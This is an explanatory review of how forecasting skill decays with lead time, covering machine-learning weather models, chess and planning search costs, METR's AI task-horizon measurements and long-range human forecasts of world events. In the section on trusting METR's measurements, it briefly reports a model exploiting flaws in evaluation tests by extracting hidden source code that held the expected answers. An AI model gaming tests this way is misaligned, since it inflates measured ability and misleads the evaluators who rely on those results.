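Neither kind of model successfully forecasts the weather on particular days far into the third week. Many meteorologists have taken two weeks as the limit for such forecasts and credited it to Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim trace it instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early global model doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. At that rate an error grows only sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimated limit depended heavily on the size of the initial errors.

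Lorenz argued in 1969 that each refinement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, which seemed to support a similar figure. In papers from 2022 to 2024, Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues accepted his model as an illustration of chaos but objected to using it to measure the real atmosphere's limit. The model lacks dissipation, such as friction, and the process by which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. According to Vonich and Hakim, Lorenz later acknowledged the problem.

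More realistic models give slightly longer limits. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that reducing the error in today's starting states tenfold would extend skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days, a gain of up to five days. By the Lyapunov formula, a tenfold reduction adds five days if errors double every day and a half. Other researchers ran pairs of almost identical simulations in models detailed enough to represent storm clouds. The differences between the two runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. In 2015, Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found skill up to about 23 days by averaging an ensemble, which cancels some of the random error.

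### Starting states fitted to the outcome

Vonich and Hakim's experiment seems to put the limit much further away. They adjusted GraphCast's starting states to fit the weather that followed. To do this, they calculated how each number in an ERA5 starting state affected the forecast's error, changed all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, reran the forecast, and repeated this many times. They fitted only two days of weather at first, then added three days at a time up to 14.

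The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% for each of the 732 starting times. In the smaller set of 61 dates, for which Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days of weather, a 15-day forecast had about the same error as an ordinary 5-day forecast. Forecasts for these dates met the threshold for useful skill, a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, for 27.5 days.

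A forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have guessed little of the correction. Adding the average of all 732 corrections to an ordinary starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. Most of each correction was specific to its day, and corrections stopped resembling each other within a day or two, so having yesterday's correction would not improve today's forecast much.

We can still learn about the atmosphere from the experiment if the adjusted states were closer to the truth, and some evidence suggests they were. The corrections were about as large as typical errors in analyses. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. There were also only 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as there were numbers to match in the longest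 stretch of weather, which limited how much of the fit could be due to chance.

The adjusted states helped less in Pangu-Weather. Improvement peaked at 21% four days ahead, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time, and some forecasts got worse. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of the adjusted states, because GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart and Pangu-Weather starts from only one, so Pangu-Weather could use only about half of the correction.

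In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and instead made a small correction to GraphCast itself, fitted separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Changing the equivalent of 0.25% of the model's settings reduced the error at ten days by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Adjusting both hardly helped further, and almost any mixture of the two worked equally well. Improving a forecast this way therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

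To separate corrections to the starting state from corrections to GraphCast's settings, the study used Pangu-Weather as a check. The study kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise corrected GraphCast's settings instead. The table shows the average reduction in error over ten days, for the same mid-atmosphere pressure field, when each model started from the adjusted state without corrections to its settings.

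| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

Most of GraphCast's improvement therefore came from compensating for its own faults. The improvement that both models share is a better guide to what more accurate measurements might achieve, although both learned from ERA5 and so may have some of the same faults. If errors double every two days, the shared 21% reduction in error extends a forecast by about 16 hours, much less than the original result suggested.

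The follow-up also weakened the claim about the atmosphere's limit. When Vonich and Hakim allowed a different correction to the model for each day of the forecast, the average error over ten days fell by 87%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. With that much freedom, a model can be adjusted to match almost any weather, whether or not the weather was predictable. They now say they are less certain that their earlier 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

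### Whether learned models miss the butterfly effect

The 30-day result also depends on how errors grow inside GraphCast. Like Pangu-Weather, it lacks the rapid early growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show. Vonich and Hakim found that small differences shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. In their first paper, they suggested that this error growth might be realistic, and that small-scale errors might have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

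Newer models have the same problem to some degree. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four that produce ensembles, including AIFS ENS, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, differences between ensemble members spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. But the paper concludes that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. At scales of about 400 km, its members began far too close together and never spread out to the expected level. The other three started with about as much spread at that scale as they could ever have, so the test could not show how a much smaller error would grow in them. The test also used only one starting date, in June 2021.

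*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the absence of the butterfly effect in neural-network forecasts to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. The first clue was that a network can learn to run the weather backwards. A model trained on ERA5 to predict the past was useful to 6.5 days back, while a matching model trained to predict forward was useful to 9.1 days ahead. Physics-based models fail almost immediately when run backwards, because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow very quickly. The network succeeds because the atmosphere it learned contains little of the small-scale motion where those errors grow fastest.

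They then tested the explanation on an artificial system of Lorenz's with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where the correct answer is known. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. The network trained on all the detail reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, didn't reproduce that growth, but it predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they bring.

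This seriously weakens the more optimistic reading of GraphCast. A network trained on coarse data fails to reproduce the butterfly effect even in the artificial system, where it certainly exists, so the effect's absence from GraphCast is not evidence that small errors matter little in the real atmosphere.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It has four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, small errors grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. In the 1-hour version, they grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but useful skill lasted only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Some of that loss may instead come from the 1-hour version taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add a little error. The 1-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

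Physics-based models have a milder version of the same trade-off. A finer grid makes them more accurate, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that each refinement improves large-scale forecasts by less than the last, partly because it adds small motions that introduce fast-growing errors.

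## How fast does the cost of planning grow with the number of steps ahead?

A weather forecaster's decisions don't change the weather, so one run of a model follows one future. An agent making a plan has to predict the result of each choice it could make, and each result leads to more choices. If the agent has *b* choices at every step (the branching factor) and looks *d* steps ahead (the planning depth), it has *b*^*d* possible futures to compare. A driver who will pass ten junctions, with three roads leading onward from each, has 3^10 = 59,049 possible routes. This exponential growth is Guinn's second reason for doubting that smarter machines would see much further than people.

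The amount of computation grows this fast only if the agent examines every sequence separately. Many of the driver's routes pass through the same junctions, so the driver can work backwards, finding the best last step from every junction, then the best last two steps, and so on. If the town has 1,000 junctions, each extra step takes 3,000 comparisons, and planning 20 steps ahead takes 60,000 comparisons instead of 3.5 billion. With this method, computation grows linearly with the number of steps, but also in proportion to the number of situations the driver could be in.

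Chess has too many legal positions, roughly 10^44, to work out the result of every one. Programmers have done this for endgames with up to seven pieces, which have about 400 trillion positions. The longest forced win they found takes 549 moves.

### Cutting branches in chess

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. Looking four plies ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences (35^4), and looking eight plies ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion.

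A method called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to at least an even position. It then checks move B and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can reject B without checking the opponent's other replies, because the opponent can always choose this one.

The size of this saving follows from what the program must prove. To show that its best move is worth at least a certain value, it must examine one move at each of its own turns and every reply at each of the opponent's, which makes *b*^(*d*/2) sequences. To show that no move is worth more than that, it must examine all of its own moves but only one good reply to each, which makes another *b*^(*d*/2). One sequence belongs to both sets, so for an even depth the total is 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1.

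| Plies ahead | All sequences | Alpha-beta, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 105 million |

In the best case, then, the program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation. This happens only if it tries the best moves first. With moves in random order it examines roughly *b*^(3*d*/4) sequences, and with the worst order it skips none. Real programs come fairly close to the best case by using a shallow search to decide which moves to try first in a deeper one.

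The growth is still exponential, but each ply now multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35. Ten times the computing power adds 1.3 plies instead of 0.65. Modern programs search deeper by spending little time on moves that look bad, though this gives up the guarantee of a correct answer. Each ply then only about doubles the work, so ten times the computing power adds about three plies.

### What computing power has bought in chess and Go

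Elo ratings measure chess players' strength. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point.

Thompson and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to games as they did to weather forecasts. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and 246 points across 104 Go programs since 1990. With either gain, a program would be expected to score about 80% against the weaker version.

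Elo ratings rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but they are a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by four, so a thousandfold increase multiplies them by about 65. Whether that is a small return depends on whether it is measured in rating points or in the odds of winning.

The chess figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power probably overstates the effect of computing power. Chess programs used 38% more of it each year and gained 37.6 points a year. By that figure, computing power would account for 34 of those points, leaving fewer than four for better methods. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a study estimating that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the IBM machine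 that beat Kasparov in 1997, needed to examine 200 million positions a second. Its designers had expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, which may be closer to the effect of hardware alone.

In Go, computing power explains 49% of the variation in playing strength, compared with 88% in chess. Part of the remaining variation came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that plays out sampled continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

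The similar slopes are a little surprising, because Go branches much faster. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so the same increase in computing power adds less depth in Go. Either an extra ply improves play more in Go, or much of the gain came from something other than depth.

### The Stockfish experiment

Guinn's own chess experiment, in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, played 100 games against itself, and Guinn stopped each one after 20 moves. Stockfish then searched each of the 100 positions repeatedly, doubling the search limit each time. The benchmark was the three best moves from a search of 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours.

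A search of 2^23 positions (8 million) was as likely to choose a benchmark move as a search of 2^30 (a billion). Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling of the search changed the chosen move about 5% of the time. Guinn concludes that after some early gains, exponentially more search brings only modest improvement. Guinn avoids Elo ratings because they work badly for very unequal players. If one player wins every game, the results don't show whether that player is twice as good as the opponent or a million times as good.

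However, agreement on moves is a poor measure of playing strength. In many positions several moves are about equally good, but in a few, one move wins and the rest lose. The experiment counts disagreements in both kinds of position equally. Nor is a 5% change trivial, since it means about two different moves in a 40-move game. Guinn's paper concedes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted implies a similar score, 60%, for a player with twice the opponent's computing power.

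Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, two nearly perfect programs will draw most of their games even if one sees much further ahead. A flat curve at this level could therefore mean that chess, like tic-tac-toe, leaves little room for better play to change the result. In that case, we could learn nothing from the curve about foresight in harder tasks.

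The benchmark also came from Stockfish, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that Stockfish makes at every depth, and it did make some. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Because most games were drawn, AlphaZero scored only 57% overall, a lead of about 50 Elo points, but Stockfish clearly had weaknesses that its extra search didn't fix.

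### Judging positions instead of searching further

AlphaZero could search less because it evaluated positions better. A program that only counts pieces has to look many moves ahead to detect a danger to its king, while one that evaluated every position perfectly would need to look only one ply ahead. AlphaZero evaluated positions with a neural network trained on games against itself. The training took about nine hours on roughly 5,000 specialised chips.

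In backgammon, both the dice and the players' choices multiply the possible futures. There are 21 different rolls and often about 20 legal ways to play each, so each turn, or ply, multiplies the possibilities by around 400. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon looked only two or three plies ahead, but its trained network made it nearly as good as the best human players.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play chess without any search. It learned to imitate about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish still had to search beforehand to produce the training data, but the network could use the results in any number of later games.

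In 2021, Andy Jones measured how training compute trades off against inference compute in AlphaZero-style programs that play the board game Hex. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute, and this tradeoff held until the program was hardly searching at all. Suppose training takes as much compute as playing 1,000 moves. Training ten times longer takes another 9,000 moves' worth of compute but saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for every move, so the extra training saves compute overall after about 9,600 moves.

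Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. This gain was somewhat larger than in the chess data, where draws reduce how often the stronger program wins.

Guinn anticipates an objection based on AlphaZero and replies that neural networks level off too. The paper's evidence is a typical learning curve, which flattens as training continues, and an image-recognition network that stopped improving as its designers added layers. Each example concerns one network design trained on one problem, so neither rules out further gains from a larger network with more data, or from a better design.

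### What the theory of planning guarantees

In chess, a move from a given position always has the same result, but in most real planning the same action can lead to different results. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a general method for such problems in 1999. Their planner uses a simulator that takes a situation and an action and returns one possible next situation. The planner calls the simulator *C* times for each of its *k* actions, then does the same from every situation returned, until it has looked *H* steps ahead. It then chooses the action with the best average result.

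Looking *H* steps ahead by sampling each of *k* actions *C* times at every step takes about (*kC*)^*H* calls to a simulator. This number doesn't depend on how many situations are possible, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. But it grows exponentially with *H*. With four actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 100 million calls, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10^16.

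*H* depends on how much the agent cares about later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a fraction γ, rewards more than a few times 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly matter. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. For example, a maze might fork in two at every step, with a single prize at the end of one path and no hints about where it is. With 30 forks there are about a billion paths, and a planner has to try half of them on average. A useful hint at each fork would reduce the search to 30 steps. In chess, a good evaluation provides roughly this kind of hint.

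Learning from experience can take much less practice than this suggests. In 2020 Ruosong Wang and colleagues proved that the number of practice attempts an agent needs must grow only with the logarithm of the task's length, refuting a 2018 conjecture by Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal that longer tasks require substantially more attempts. Yuanzhi Li, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang removed even the logarithmic growth in 2021, but their method needs a number of attempts that is exponential in the number of situations the agent can face.

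These results assume a limited number of situations, the same rules at every step, and a total reward that stays on the same scale however long the task is. Under those conditions, a longer attempt takes more time but also teaches the agent more, because the agent sees the same rules at work more times. The results are consistent with the maze, because there the number of situations doubles with every fork and what the agent learns at one fork doesn't help at the next.

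An agent that has learned an imperfect model of its environment may plan better by looking less far ahead, as Jiang and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). A short horizon makes the agent ignore some later rewards, but a long one lets errors in its model accumulate. A long horizon also gives the agent more plans to choose from, so it is more likely to pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong. In their experiments, the best horizon was shorter than the task's actual horizon when data were scarce, and it grew longer with more data.

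In their guarantee, the part of the bound due to model error grows with the square of the effective horizon and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Going from 10 steps to 100 makes it 100 times larger, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data. This worst-case bound is only a rough guide, and real problems usually need less data. Still, it means that using extra computing power to plan further ahead can make decisions worse if the agent's model doesn't improve too.

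### Reliability over many steps

In a long task, an agent often knows what to do next and only has to keep doing it correctly. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, it finishes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
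|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For a reliable agent, the task length it can complete half the time is close to 0.69 divided by its failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it increases the length tenfold, from about 69 steps to 693. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of its errors also reaches 693 steps.

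In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models can carry out a plan without making mistakes. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave the models both the plan and the facts. Each model received a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for far more turns, even when smaller ones were also perfect on a single turn.

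Reliability also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't account for. This was partly because a model was more likely to make a mistake when the record of its earlier answers contained errors. Making the models bigger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

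### How long a task AI systems can complete

Real tasks don't come in identical steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed experts on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the experts' times. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

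The paper credits the increase mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, and also to better reasoning and tool use. The explanation in METR's summary of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual steps. That fits the reliability formula fairly well, but not exactly. If every step had the same failure rate, the horizon at 80% success would be about a third of the horizon at 50%. In METR's early data it was closer to a fifth, perhaps because some tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

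Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a model's time horizon depends on the computation used to train it. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use the same methods and differ mainly in size. On logarithmic scales, the 30 data points fell close to parallel straight lines with a slope of about 0.45. Ten times the training computation therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the computation.

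A straight line on those scales is a power law. The computation grows roughly as the horizon to the power 2.2, so the growth is polynomial rather than exponential. A thousand times as much computation would extend a one-hour horizon to 23 hours, but would add only about four plies to an ideal alpha-beta search.

The evidence for this law is thin, because it comes from two model families and most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. The line also bends slightly at the top, so larger models may gain less. Part of the bend disappeared when Whitfill and colleagues accounted for some models having too little training data for their size, but a curve still fitted slightly better than a line.

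METR published its latest measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

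A working week is about 22 times o3's 110 minutes. With the slope of 0.45, an increase that large would take about 900 times as much training computation if methods stayed the same. The training computation of leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year, or roughly tenfold over the year and a half between the two models. If the slope is even roughly right, better methods account for most of the gain.

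### How far to trust the measurements

The exact horizons are uncertain, especially for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. The suite behind the November figure has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates.

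Cheating makes the numbers harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, such as by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts.

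However, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the early growth in horizons may have come from crossing the range where difficulty barely changed.

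Ordinary work also looks harder for AI than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees give to AI to estimate how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures for these models from a general index of AI ability, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. A large gap is still plausible, because benchmark tasks need a clear test of success, which much real work lacks.

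METR's November update supports this. Some of its new tasks require judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the AI designs good enough to use, although the best, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

### Long tasks and distant events

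A week-long task horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not to how far ahead a model can foresee events. The model may finish in an hour. Converting 500 files to a new format may take a programmer a week, but the programmer can change one file, run the tests and fix whatever broke before going on to the next, and never has to predict anything beyond the next test. Forecasting who will win an election in two years takes only an hour or two of work, but requires predicting much further ahead.

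Mistakes are also unusually easy to recover from in software, because the same program with the same input normally gives the same result, and an agent can undo a change that fails. Errors in a weather forecast, by contrast, grow and can't be corrected until new observations arrive. So the power law for task horizons is evidence about keeping a long series of actions on track, but provides little evidence about how far ahead an AI system can predict.

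*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes foresight, which it defines as anticipating how the surroundings will change, from making a plan to reach a goal. In its example, a household robot plans to open a window to let out smoke but doesn't anticipate that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

One study gave nine AI models, up to GPT-5, a simulator in which to try out actions before taking them. In the tasks that involved acting, such as pushing boxes around a puzzle or moving a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Most of the models outside the GPT-5 family still did slightly worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some used it less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they got. The models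 could get accurate predictions with almost no effort, but they had difficulty knowing when to ask for one and what to do with the answer. Stronger models may have improved on this since.

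## How quickly do human forecasts of world events lose accuracy with time?

To measure how human forecasts of world events lose accuracy with lead time, we need the records of people who made forecasts years ago. Weather forecasters can measure how fast errors grow by running a model twice from slightly different starting states. For wars, elections and inventions, there are no agreed equations to run, and we can't restart history with one small change to see how soon the two versions diverge. Social events therefore have no known Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small initial differences grow.

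### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

The longest good record comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country and rounded every answer to the nearest 10%.

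The table gives their Brier scores, which are the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The baseline gives every case the same probability, the share of cases in which the change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| Forecast | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
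|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that tested a nuclear weapon within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They gave an average of 37% to the borders that changed within 25 years, slightly less than the 41% the other forecasters gave.

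Tetlock and colleagues calculate that errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But a Brier score can rise without any loss of skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, which makes the baseline's score worse too. Border forecasters removed about a third of the baseline's error at five and ten years, and about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists removed none of it at five years, two-thirds at ten and half at 25. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places, but they don't show a steady decline.

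A 25-year forecast of this kind also covers events in the near future. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, a year after the second round of forecasts, and the tests counted towards that round's 5-, 10- and 25-year scores.

The evidence is thin. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on them. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. And because history ran only once, some forecasters may have scored well partly by luck. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the non-specialists did, and scored better because none occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score on that question would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-specialists.

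Records for shorter lead times, which Luke Muehlhauser reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, also show a fairly slow decline in accuracy. In the published scores from Tetlock's earlier research, experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at longer lead times, mostly three to five years. This research is often cited as showing that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, but accuracy was already low at one or two years and fell only slightly after that.

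In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, who had ranked among the most accurate people in such tournaments, did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

### Predicting whether and predicting when

Some events are hard to foresee even a day ahead. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens by a deadline, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Of 208 geopolitical events with no announced date, such as military strikes, the market gave only 56% at least an even chance a day before the first news report. For 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates are known in advance, the prices a day ahead were right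 every time.

Polymarket reports a much higher accuracy of 90.4% a month ahead. But 74% of its yes-or-no questions end in "no", so a market that missed most of the events that happened could still look accurate. The measure that Fan and colleagues use can instead make good forecasts look bad, because it counts a 40% forecast as a miss whenever the event happens, even though events with a true probability of 40% should happen about 40% of the time.

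Traders often knew that an event was likely without knowing when it would happen. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, they put the chance of a strike by that date at 20%, and by the end of the year at 75%. Across 282 sets of contracts with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. This helps explain how nuclear specialists could do well 25 years ahead while traders did badly a day ahead. The specialists had to name the right countries, but a test in any of the 25 years would count.

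### Technology forecasts and their scoring rules

Studies of technology forecasts seem to contradict each other, largely because only some require a forecast to get the date right. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that about 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Yet Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gave 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 an average accuracy score of 0.76 out of 1.

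Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event occurred within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. A 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2010 would count as correct if it arrived between 2004 and 2016. The drop to 14% occurred even though longer forecasts had a wider window.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020 as a fully tested system, a commercial product or a system in use, no matter when it had arrived. Partly correct forecasts received partial credit. Under this rule, a technology predicted in 1990 for 2010 that arrived in 1998 would count as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

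The military study also has no baseline, so we can't tell how many of its 81 forecasts were easy. One forecast was that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, which has them, had already flown in 1989. The study didn't count important technologies that nobody predicted, and all ten assessors worked for the US Army. Its figure of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of skill, though it shows that many writers in the 1990s had a reasonable idea of what was coming.

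Measured accuracy depends on the subject of the forecast as well as the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar difference among 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Steady improvements in computing were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extrapolate from them.

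### Trends and departures from trends

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how errors in forecasts of technology costs grow with time. Using data on 53 technologies, they took the cost trend up to a past date, extended it forward, and compared the result with what happened.

Their basic model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock of typical size *K*. Shocks accumulate but partly cancel, so after τ years their total is typically *K*√τ. The forecaster must also estimate the trend, and with *m* past yearly changes to learn from, the estimate is off by about *K*/√*m* per year. Adding the two sources of error gives a typical forecast error of

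*K*√(τ + τ²/*m*).

When the trend is estimated from 15 past yearly changes in cost, a 20-year forecast has about 2.6 times the error of a five-year one. If errors doubled every five years, the ratio would be eight. An endless record of past costs would remove the error in estimating the trend, but not the error from shocks that haven't happened yet. The model fitted the data well once Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks to carry over partly from one year to the next.

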